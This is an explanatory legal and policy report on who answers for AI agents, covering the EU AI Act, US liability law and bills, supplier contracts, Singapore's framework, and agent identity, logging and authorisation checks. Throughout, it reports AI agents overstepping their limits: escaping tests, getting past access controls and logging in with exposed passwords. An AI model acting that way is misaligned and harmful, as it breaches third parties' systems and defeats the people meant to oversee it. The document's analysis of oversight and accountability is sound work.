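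In this example, an officer stands between the model and the weapon, which is a safeguard if the officer has the time and information to question the list. An officer who receives 300 names a day may pass them on without checking them. A drone with a reliable network link could also request instructions directly from a hosted model. OpenAI would be more likely to notice that, because the drone would have to send a steady stream of requests, which OpenAI could cut off.

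The published contract language allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and safety and oversight protocols. Whether a particular use of the list is lawful depends on facts OpenAI may not have, such as who reviewed it and what happened next. OpenAI would need records from the department's targeting system to find out, which it does not get by hosting the model.

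## The EU AI Act and agents hosted outside the Union

The European Union's AI Act applies to AI systems that companies sell in the Union, or whose results people use there, wherever the servers are. American export rules, by contrast, depend on who makes the chips and who rents them. The Act's text fairly clearly covers an American agent that screens job applicants in Spain, although the main duties will not start until December 2027. It is much less clear whether the Act covers an unreleased agent that enters a European computer during a test. The European Commission, which enforces part of the Act, now faces that question in the cases of OpenAI and Anthropic.

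### Whom the Act covers

The Act places duties on the "provider" of an AI system or model, the company that releases it under its own name. For a hosted agent, the provider is the agent's supplier, which is usually not the cloud company that owns the machines.

Article 2 sets the territorial scope. Three of its rules, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, matter most for agents hosted abroad. The Act applies to:

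- suppliers that put an AI system or a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever they are based;
- deployers based in the Union;
- suppliers and deployers based elsewhere, if the output of their AI system "is used in the Union".

None of these rules depends on where the agent's servers are. A Spanish hotel chain that rents an agent running in Oregon is a deployer in the Union. If the chain instead hires a New York recruitment firm, which runs the agent and emails a shortlist to Madrid, the firm is covered because the chain uses the output in Spain. Moving the agent to Frankfurt might help with data protection rules but would not change whether the AI Act applies.

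It is unsettled whether the rule on output covers a company that did not intend its output to be used in the Union. A legal article, *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024), notes that the Act's preamble refers to output "intended to be used" in the Union, while Article 2 says only "used". Suppose the New York firm prepares the shortlist for an American client, who forwards it to Madrid without telling the firm. The firm is covered under the wording of Article 2 but not under that of the preamble. Courts use a preamble to interpret EU law but cannot let it override an article, so the firm would be unwise to rely on it. Still, a court might read Article 2 more narrowly, because the literal reading makes a company responsible for a use it could not foresee.

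### A representative inside the Union

A supplier outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative inside it before selling a high-risk system there. Developers of general-purpose models have a similar duty, unless the model is open-source and has no "systemic risk", which roughly means the potential for serious harm across the Union. Under Article 2, as Better Regulation reproduces it, the Act also applies to the representatives.

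The representative checks that the supplier has drawn up the required technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers requests from the authorities. If it believes the supplier is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the authorities. This gives regulators a contact in Europe, but the representative normally lacks the credentials to stop an agent itself. It can pass on an order to do so, and only the supplier can carry it out. A developer that sells nothing in the Union needs no representative, so a European harmed by its test agent would have to find the company on their own.

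### How the Act classifies an agent

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission argues in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the existing definitions are enough. ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) reported this guidance in May. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has some kind of interface, which makes it an AI system, so the rules on both models and systems apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has invited bids for outside help in evaluating their safety.

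*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the July 2026 law that amended the Act, lists "Agentic AI" among emerging technologies. But the list only classifies the bodies that certify high-risk systems by what they are competent to assess, and creates no duties for agents.

The Act's requirements for an agent therefore depend mostly on what the agent does. An agent that filters job applications is high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, while one that tracks lamp prices is not. The exception for narrow preparatory tasks does not cover systems that profile people, and ranking applicants almost always involves profiling.

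### What human oversight requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, guard against trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. These measures should be as strict as the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy warrant. A stop button would be a poor fit for an always-on agent if it ended the current run but left the next one scheduled.

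Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

No court appears to have ruled on whether a person who can intervene only after the event meets these requirements. The text does not generally require approval in advance, and it refers to the power to "reverse" an output, which is possible only after the system has produced it. The legislators chose to require prior approval only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

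But the oversight also has to be effective. Suppose a hiring agent rejects 200 applicants at 3 a.m. and a manager reads its summary at 9 a.m. If the rejections are still in the outbox, she can correct them. If the agent has already sent them, she can write to people again, though some may have accepted other jobs. If it has also sent somebody a contract, her review comes too late to keep the job open. Review after the event can probably satisfy Article 14, but only if the result is reversible and the reviewer sees enough to know what to reverse.

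Some harm cannot be detected from a single night's work. Suppose that over a month the agent puts forward 90 of 300 men and 60 of 300 women. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives z = 2.8, a difference that chance would produce less than once in a hundred months if the agent treated both groups alike. On one night with ten applicants of each sex, the same rates would yield three men and two women, too few for a manager to draw a conclusion. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, argue that a purely reactive overseer finds violations only after the harm. They propose software that runs tests like this one continuously and tightens an agent's limits as the warning signs grow. They have built a version but have not yet measured how well it works.

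### Duties on the model underneath

The developer of a general-purpose model has its own duties, regardless of what any particular agent is doing. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises them. Every developer must prepare technical documents, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also test it for weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Publishing the model under an open licence does not remove these additional duties. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy and tool use can be factors in deciding whether it poses systemic risk.

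| | High-risk system | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Supplier and deployer | Developer of the model |
| Main concern | Safe use for a particular purpose | Large-scale risks from the model itself |
| A person able to override each output | Required | Not required |
| Who receives reports of serious incidents | A national authority, or the AI Office if it supervises the system | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
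| When duties start | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, the ordinary reporting deadline is 15 days after the supplier becomes aware of the incident. For general-purpose models, the Act's only deadline is "without undue delay", which leaves more room for argument about how long a developer may investigate before reporting.

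### A hiring agent for a Spanish hotel chain

Suppose the hotel chain rents its agent from an American company that also trained the underlying model. The agent runs in Oregon. Every night it reads new applications, rejects some and passes the rest to a manager.

Some rules already apply. Since August 2026, suppliers have had to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* notes that the Commission's guidelines on this rule include agents among their examples. EU data protection law also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect a person, and its preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The chain therefore needs real human involvement now, whatever the AI Act's timetable is.

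The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

If the supplier first put an agent on the market before December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers deployers, so the hotel chain could keep using such an agent without the oversight that Articles 14 and 26 require. Hosted agents rarely stay the same for long, and replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change, but the Regulation does not settle this.

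The AI Office would supervise the supplier, because it made both the model and the agent, while Spanish authorities would supervise the hotel chain. If the supplier had built the agent on another company's model, national authorities would normally supervise both companies. If the Spanish authority suspected the supplier of breaking the Act, it could ask the AI Office to investigate. The Office would have up to four months to say whether it would do so, and the agent could complete about 120 more nightly runs in that time.

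The AI Office could order the supplier to explain the agent, provide access to it and preserve its records. Some developers delete request logs after 30 days, so a preservation order could save evidence, but only if it arrived in time. Officials could also inspect remotely, but they may enter only premises in the Union. They could search the supplier's office in Dublin, if it had one, but not the data centre in Oregon.

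If a hotel chain does not buy a hiring agent and a manager instead tells a general assistant to sort job applications, the chain takes on the supplier's duties. Article 25 places these duties on any deployer that uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. The original supplier must then hand over documents and help with testing, unless it has clearly prohibited high-risk use. If the terms of service include that prohibition, the chain could be legally responsible for the design of an agent it cannot inspect.

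### Who has the final say over an action

A deployer can have a duty to oversee an agent without having much power over it. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) compares two views on who should make the final decision. One favours the developer, because it best understands the model's abilities and dangers. The other favours the organisation that authorises an action and bears the consequences, because the developer doesn't know that organisation's contracts, approval rules or local law. Wang prefers the second view for business decisions but accepts that developers should control the release of dangerous abilities.

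Wang finds that the EU leans towards the developer. Deployers may organise their own staff, but only within a system of oversight that the supplier designs. In the hotel chain's case, the supplier could update a filter overnight and change which applicants the agent rejects. The manager would still have a legal duty to oversee the agent, but she could use only the controls the supplier had given her. Article 26 requires her to have authority, which the chain can grant her within the company, but the chain cannot give her access to the supplier's software.

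Wang proposes that the deployer keep its own approval step and record for each important action, whichever company's agent carries it out. This would help the manager, but the paper compares policy documents and does not test the design. Wang also assumes that the deployer bears the consequences. In hiring, rejected applicants bear many of them, and Hugging Face was harmed by a test it had no part in authorising. It might be better to let either company stop the agent, but require the hotel chain's approval before any rejection goes out.

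### A test agent in a German agency's portal

Suppose an American developer gives an unreleased model research tasks on the live internet, and the agent gets past the access controls on a German agency's statistics portal, much as OpenAI's agent did in Australia.

Article 2 probably does not cover this case. The developer has not put the model on the Union market. The rule on output might apply, because the Act's definition of an AI system includes decisions that "can influence physical or virtual environments", and the agent's requests did influence a German server. But the agency received those requests through its portal, which is not using the agent's output in any ordinary sense.

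The Act also has two research exclusions. One covers systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not "testing in real world conditions".

The Act defines real-world testing narrowly, as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. A developer who runs an agent on the live internet only to see what it can do is not checking compliance, and could argue that the exclusion still applies even though the agent seems to be in the real world. That result would be perverse, because a company that wants to try out a hiring system on real applicants before release needs a testing plan, approval from an authority and, in most cases, the participants' consent,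 while a company that gives an experimental agent unrestricted internet access might need none of these.

Even if the exclusion did not apply, the rules on systems would impose little here, because a research assistant is not on the high-risk list. The remaining duties concern the model. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* notes that Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use.

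If the test agent ran on a model the developer already sold in the Union, those duties would almost certainly apply, because the exclusion covers only testing before release. In the Hugging Face attack, this would apply at most to the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and not to those that ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model. One way to reconcile the two provisions is to read them as requiring a developer to account for the risks of development once it brings the model to market. On that reading, the Act would never cover a model that its developer shelved for behaving badly.

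Lawyers and the Commission disagree about how far the AI Act's research exclusion extends. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports lawyers' view that the exclusion puts testing out of the Act's reach. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told the press that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example. However, the exclusion ends when a company puts a model on the market or into service, and a company does neither when its model breaks out of a sandbox.

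The official's test would not clearly help the German agency either. The developer gave the agent internet access, so it did not escape, and reading some statistics hardly affects a market. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the Commission's plans said the incidents could instead amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory is more promising because it relies on a duty in Article 55 rather than a new exception. The Commission would still have to explain why that duty covers a model nobody can buy. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a copy of the Commission's list of planned guidance, records that stakeholders have asked for clearer advice on both exclusions.

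The developer might not have to report the intrusion even if Article 55 applied. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Reading aggregate statistics has none of these results, though reading patients' records could. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed a voluntary code of practice that, according to Punto Informatico, commits them to reporting security incidents, so a signatory might report an intrusion that the Act does not cover. German criminal law would apply separately, but prosecutors would have the same difficulty proving intention as in Australia.

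### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Australia's closest computer offence would allow a fine of up to A$198,000.

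The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for the agents and other systems it supervises, until a company obeys an order. For the same company, that would be about €2.7 million a day. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). None of the prohibitions is aimed at agents that break into computers.

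The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, and *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) to 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and summaries of training data.

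OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Commission documents about their summer incidents. Constantin, relaying Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), writes that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The office asked how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek reports that the replies arrived on 24 November.

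By early December the EU had not opened formal proceedings against the two companies, although several headlines say it is investigating them. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found a breach or imposed a fine in either case.

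The AI Office has limited staff for enforcement. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Regulation 2026/1744 requires the AI Office to have adequate resources but does not set a staffing level. The detailed procedure for cases about AI systems was still a draft when the Future of Life Institute commented on it in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

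The Commission also has to consider how the US government would react, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The Commission could end a case without a fine by accepting binding commitments from the developer, for example to limit test agents' access to the internet. That might protect European computers sooner than a long court case, but it would not settle what the research exclusion means for other developers.

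## Who answers for an agent: a US bill, supplier contracts and Singapore's framework

A fine under the EU's AI Act goes to public funds, so it does not compensate a company whose computers an agent has broken into. To recover its costs, the company has to find somebody legally responsible. That is difficult under US law when nobody meant the agent to break in. Two senators have proposed a bill that would make it easier.

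Suppose a furniture shop in Ohio asks a hosted agent to compare lamp prices. The agent finds a password that an engineer at a Texas supplier accidentally left in public code. It logs in and copies the supplier's confidential price list. The supplier spends $40,000 investigating the intrusion and securing its systems. Real agents have done similar things. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that OpenAI has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' behaviour, which included using exposed credentials.

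### An agent nobody can sue

Nobody can sue, fine or imprison software. US legal developments suggest that responsibility for an agent generally falls on the people and companies behind it, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Four parties could be responsible here.

| Party | What it could have done | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, which also hosts the agent | Block the use of passwords the customer did not supply | Earlier tests in which the model used passwords it had found |
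| Cloud provider | Suspend the account after a warning | A complaint that it ignored |
| Deployer, the shop | Limit the agent to approved websites | A decision to turn off approvals |
| User, the employee who typed the request | Give a narrower instruction and check the work | An instruction to get the prices by any means |

The cloud provider is probably the hardest to hold responsible, because it generally could not see what the agent was doing.

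If the agent had ordered unwanted lamps, the shop would probably have to pay for them. Nearly every state has adopted a law under which software can make a binding contract that no person has reviewed. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* explains that a user can authorise an agent through its settings, or by repeatedly letting it do the same kind of task. A company can also approve an act afterwards by knowingly accepting its benefits. If the shop learned where the price list came from and used it anyway, it might become responsible for the intrusion.

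Without such approval, lawyers differ on how far the shop or the developer answers for the agent. Dickinson Wright notes that an influential summary of US agency law treats a program as its user's tool, and concludes that the user is responsible for what it does. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, is less optimistic for victims. Even a careful employer is liable for an employee's wrongdoing at work, but software is not an employee and has no legal duties to break. The supplier would therefore have to show that a person or company was itself at fault.

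### What existing US law requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation and lets a victim who has lost at least $5,000 sue for compensation. The supplier's $40,000 loss meets that threshold. But the employee intended only to compare prices, and the developer intended only to run a service, so the claim has much the same weakness as a prosecution in the Medicare case. The Act also rules out civil claims under it for negligent software design, so the supplier could not use it to sue the developer on that ground instead.

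The Act can cover a computer abroad if its use affects US commerce, so a Japanese supplier could try the same claim against an American developer. The supplier would also have to prove intent.

Two lawsuits are testing state law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime and unfair competition laws. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop the company developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. In response to the California suit, OpenAI points to its published technical report and its decision to hold back a model that did not meet its safety standards. Neither case appears to have produced a ruling on who answers for the agents.

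The Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Negligence does not require intention. At a Washington discussion reported in *Panel* (Keith, 2026), Aaron Rieke, a former Commission official, said a victim generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises. The last requirement could be a problem for the supplier, because many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses and the agent damaged nothing physical.

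Deciding which precautions are reasonable is also hard. US courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average. Suppose that each year one in 100 shops using this agent causes an intrusion costing $40,000. The average harm per shop is $400 a year, so a shop could reasonably decline to pay $5,000 for monitoring. A developer with 10,000 such customers can expect 100 intrusions a year, costing $4 million. A $1 million filter that stopped half of them would prevent $2 million of harm, so on these figures the developer would be careless to omit it.

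But only the developer is likely to know the one-in-100 rate. Weil argues that fault is hard to prove because the defendant holds most of the evidence and even developers cannot verify whether a model is safe. He thinks Hugging Face's best argument would be that OpenAI was unreasonable to relax its models' safeguards, but he doubts it would succeed, because testing a less restricted model has real benefits. He wrote soon after OpenAI admitted its part. The alerts that came to light later probably strengthen a negligence claim, including the one on June 27, after which staff let the test continue.

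### Defences and other routes to liability

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The supplier would still have to prove the rest of its case.

AB 316 is also less helpful when agents from several companies work together. Suppose the shop's agent passes the price search to another company's agent, which calls a third company's agent to log in. Srinivasan (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems*, notes that no person chose this combination, and the shop might not know which agents took part. A court could divide responsibility among the companies, but it would need records of what each agent passed to the next.

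Another approach would let courts infer intention from an agent's conduct. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* describes a proposal by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who point out that courts already attribute intention to corporations, which have no minds. They would consider five factors:

- how far the agent went beyond its instructions;
- whether it persisted when it met obstacles;
- whether its designers encouraged people to rely on it;
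- how well anyone can explain its behaviour;
- how risky the setting was.

In the lamp example, logging in with somebody else's password would count strongly under the first factor. But the factors show more about the agent than about whether the shop or the developer could have prevented the intrusion. They are also proposals for civil cases, not an established legal test. Speakers at the Washington panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent did something unlawful.

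Weil favours strict liability, under which a developer would pay for certain harms even if it had been careful. US law already applies this rule to some activities that stay dangerous despite reasonable care, and to people who keep wild animals. He also argues that treating agents as employees would not be enough, because an employer is generally not liable for an employee who abandons the job to pursue a private aim. A developer might therefore be liable if its agent hacked a company to complete an assigned task, but not if the agent did so to pursue a goal of its own, even though the second agent could easily be more dangerous.

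Under strict liability, the supplier would not have to argue about which precautions were reasonable. But careful developers would also have to pay damages, and the rule might discourage tests that find dangerous abilities before release. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that exposing software to ordinary injury claims could bring innovation to a dramatic halt. The case for strict liability seems strongest when a developer tests its own agents, because the developer chooses the task, benefits from it and can stop the run. The case is weaker for the shop, which has little information about the model and few ways to change it.

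### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the bill's separate rules for agent operators and developers.

Under the bill, an operator would fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if it knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly" caused damage or loss through hacking. The Act provides for criminal penalties and lets victims sue. One of its offences already requires only recklessness about the damage, but the defendant must have intended the access. The bill would apparently replace that requirement of intent with a requirement that the operator knew it was running an agent.

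A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to build reasonable safeguards against hacking when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. The leading developers test their models for this ability, so most of them could hardly deny knowing about it. Cases against them would probably depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is also the hard question in negligence cases.

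The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop operators or developers from committing, attempting or conspiring to commit hacking offences. A court order might prevent another intrusion, but it would rarely come in time to stop one already under way.

The word "recklessly" could be hard to apply because it is unclear how an agent could knowingly take a risk in the legal sense. If courts looked for recklessness in the agent, they would need a test like the one Gervais and Nay propose. If they looked for it in the shop operating the agent, the supplier would have to show that the shop knew of the danger. A small shop using a well-known product with its normal settings would probably not be reckless, but one that had been warned about stolen passwords and turned off the safeguards might be.

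Accounts also differ on the standard for developers. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, published shortly before the announcement, reports Hawley saying that prosecutors could charge companies that know what their agents can do. "Had reason to know" is broader because it would cover a company that never tested its model. The broader standard would remove an incentive to avoid testing, but it would also allow a criminal conviction for something close to carelessness.

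The bill does not appear to create a separate category for cloud providers. A provider that only rents out machines would probably not be an operator. A developer that runs the agent's loop for its customers might be one, and could then face the rules for both developers and operators. An employee who starts an agent at work might also count as an operator.

OpenAI was both developer and operator in the Hugging Face attack. The US Constitution bars retrospective criminal laws, so prosecutors could not use the new offences for that attack, but a similar one would be much easier to prosecute under the bill than under existing law. Murphy says the heads of large AI companies would face prison, but prosecutors would probably still need evidence about each executive's own decisions. Like Australia's possible "failure to prevent" offence, the bill focuses less on what the company intended than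 on what it did to prevent harm.

Congress has not passed the bill, which may not even have been formally introduced in the Senate. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it, but Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says only that they "announced" it. Either way, it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

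Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. This may help Murphy, but President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, could veto the bill. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, Crowell & Moring (2026) sees interest in AI safety from both parties but considers the timing and scope of any law uncertain. Another proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

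### "Solely responsible"

The senators want developers to bear more of the cost, but some contracts put it on customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI suppliers, unnamed in the opening summary, has changed its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

Such a term binds the developer and the shop because they agreed to it. The Texas supplier did not, so if it has a valid negligence claim against the developer, the term does not defeat that claim.

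The contract can still decide who ends up paying. Suppose a court finds the developer 70% responsible for the supplier's $40,000 loss and the shop 30% responsible. The developer owes $28,000 and the shop $12,000. If the contract includes an indemnity, in which the shop promises to reimburse the developer for claims by outsiders, the developer can demand its $28,000 back and the shop bears the whole loss. If the shop is bankrupt, the developer still owes the supplier $28,000 and has no practical way to recover it.

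The words "solely responsible" might only stop the shop from suing the developer over the shop's own losses, and may not amount to an indemnity. The shop's lawyer would need to check the rest of the contract for a promise to reimburse, a limit on the developer's liability, and exceptions for serious misconduct. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce very unfair terms, though a business usually has less protection than a consumer.

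A contract cannot transfer criminal guilt either. If the developer committed an offence by leaving out safeguards, its customer could not agree to be convicted in its place.

These terms continue an old practice. According to Hyperdimensional, software companies have long sold their products "as is" and disclaimed liability in contracts that customers cannot negotiate. Makers of physical goods once did the same, until US courts stopped accepting it. A separate bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would prohibit AI developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

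There is a reasonable case for making the customer pay for some mistakes. The shop knows which websites its agent needs and which employees are careless, and a developer cannot check every customer's setup. But a term that covers every mistake also makes the shop pay for faults in the model that it could not have found, and gives the developer less reason to fix them, at least until outsiders sue or customers leave.

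### Singapore's framework

Singapore has tried to settle who is responsible for an agent before anything goes wrong. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, guidance for organisations that build or buy agents. The framework is voluntary, so breaching it is not an offence, and it gives outsiders harmed by an agent no new right to compensation.

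An organisation following the framework first decides whether a task suits an agent, given how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could reverse it. It then limits the agent's tools and data to what the task needs. The Ohio shop could let its agent read public price pages but give it no way to log in to other companies' sites.

The organisation also assigns responsibility to people, from the managers who approve the agent's use to the staff who supervise it. A person must approve certain actions, particularly high-stakes or irreversible ones. People who approve many requests can stop reading them carefully, so the framework recommends checking whether the oversight still works. The simplest way for a small shop to follow this advice would be to name one person who reviews the agent's permissions and can turn it off.

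Singapore's framework recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to a person, a department or another agent that supervises it. An agent working for an employee should not have more access than the employee has. The framework also recommends testing agents before deployment, launching them gradually, and logging and monitoring their activity afterwards. Users should know what the agent can do and whom to contact if it fails.

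Singapore's framework would not bind an Ohio shop, and it sets no penalty for organisations in Singapore that ignore it. But published guidance can influence a negligence case. A victim could cite it as evidence that limits on access are a normal precaution, and a company that had followed it could argue that it had been careful. The guidance would have less influence if few companies adopted it.

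### Tracing the intrusion

The Texas supplier's records show a login with its own engineer's password from a data centre's internet address. A criminal, the engineer or an agent could have logged in.

If the agent had presented a digital identity, the supplier could have followed it back. The identity would name the company that issued it and give a reference for the agent. The issuer could find the shop's account, and the shop could find the employee. The developer's log would then show what happened during the run. A useful entry would record:

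- the time, the agent and the version of the model;
- the person who set the task and the permissions in force;
- the tool call, including the address it contacted;
- the response, including any refusal.

These records help establish who is responsible. If the log shows that the employee approved the login, the case against the shop is stronger. If it shows that a filter failed, the developer comes under scrutiny. If it shows ten earlier warnings, the developer can hardly claim it had no reason to know of the problem.

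Two US bills would encourage this kind of identification. A House bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would give NIST, the federal standards institute, a year to write standards that help companies identify the agents on their networks and who is behind them. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but that the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to follow them.

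Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) dates to July 21, would require large online platforms to let users authorise agents to act for them. The draft defined a large platform as one with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. The Texas supplier's site would be far too small to meet that definition.

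### Checking actions and records

An identity helps after an intrusion, but a check at the moment of action might prevent one. Wang proposes making this check a separate approval step. Before the agent logs in anywhere, a program outside the model would check whether the shop has authorised that site, account and purpose. The shop has no account with the supplier, so the program would block the login, whatever reasons the model generated. It would still let the agent read public prices, and the employee would not have to approve every page.

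The check works only if every route to the outside passes through it, and OpenAI's package store was an unplanned one. The rules also have to cover the harmful action. A rule that allowed "research on supplier websites" might let the login through. Wang did not test the approval step, so there is no measurement of how often it would stop an agent or block legitimate work.

The supplier also needs to trust the log, which belongs to a company it may be suing. Srinivasan argues that governments should require records that let investigators trace harm through several companies' agents. Her article is a legal argument and includes no test of such a system.

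One way to make the records checkable is to give each entry a fingerprint that others can recompute. The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns any text into a short string. Finding another text with the same string is practically impossible. The software calculates the fingerprint of entry n as h(n) = H(h(n−1), entry n), where H is the hash function and h(n−1) is the previous fingerprint. If the developer changes entry 40 of a 100-entry log, fingerprints 40 to 100 change. If an outside organisation received the last fingerprint on the night of the intrusion, the supplier can later recalculate the chain and check whether its last fingerprint matches the one the organisation received.

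The public logs used for websites' security certificates already rely on related methods, so the technique is well established. But a matching chain proves only that nobody changed the entries after the outside organisation received the fingerprint, not that the developer recorded every action or recorded them truthfully. The supplier's own server records would help, because a login that appears there but not in the developer's log reveals a missing entry.

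If the authorisation rules are ordinary software and the log preserves their version and inputs, investigators or anyone else with access could also rerun them to see whether they allow the login. The model's own reasoning is much harder to reproduce, because the same prompt can produce different text on different runs. The log would also contain the shop's private business information, so a court or an independent examiner might have to inspect it on the supplier's behalf.

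### Agents outside the system

All of these controls work only if people choose to use them or are forced to. A criminal running an open-weight model at home would not register it, keep an accurate log or install a program that rejects stolen passwords. Checks on cloud customers would also miss that model.

Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a framework that accounts for this difference. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain compare AI systems to animals in medieval English law. The law dealt with dangerous dogs through their owners. Wolves were also dangerous but had no owner to hold responsible, so people tried to eliminate them. Similarly, a liability rule can make the developer or the shop more careful, but it has little effect on an agent that nobody will admit to running.

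A website could refuse all visitors without an approved identity. If 10,000 unidentified visitors arrived each day and 100 were agents, this rule would also turn away 9,900 people unless they proved who they were, and then they could no longer read the site anonymously. A more sensible rule would require identity for payments, new accounts and changes to data, and leave public pages open.

Even this would not have protected the Texas supplier. The agent logged in as an engineer, so nothing would have triggered a check for an agent's identity. A second login step, such as a code sent to the engineer's phone, would probably have stopped the agent, registered or not, and would have worked equally well against a human thief.
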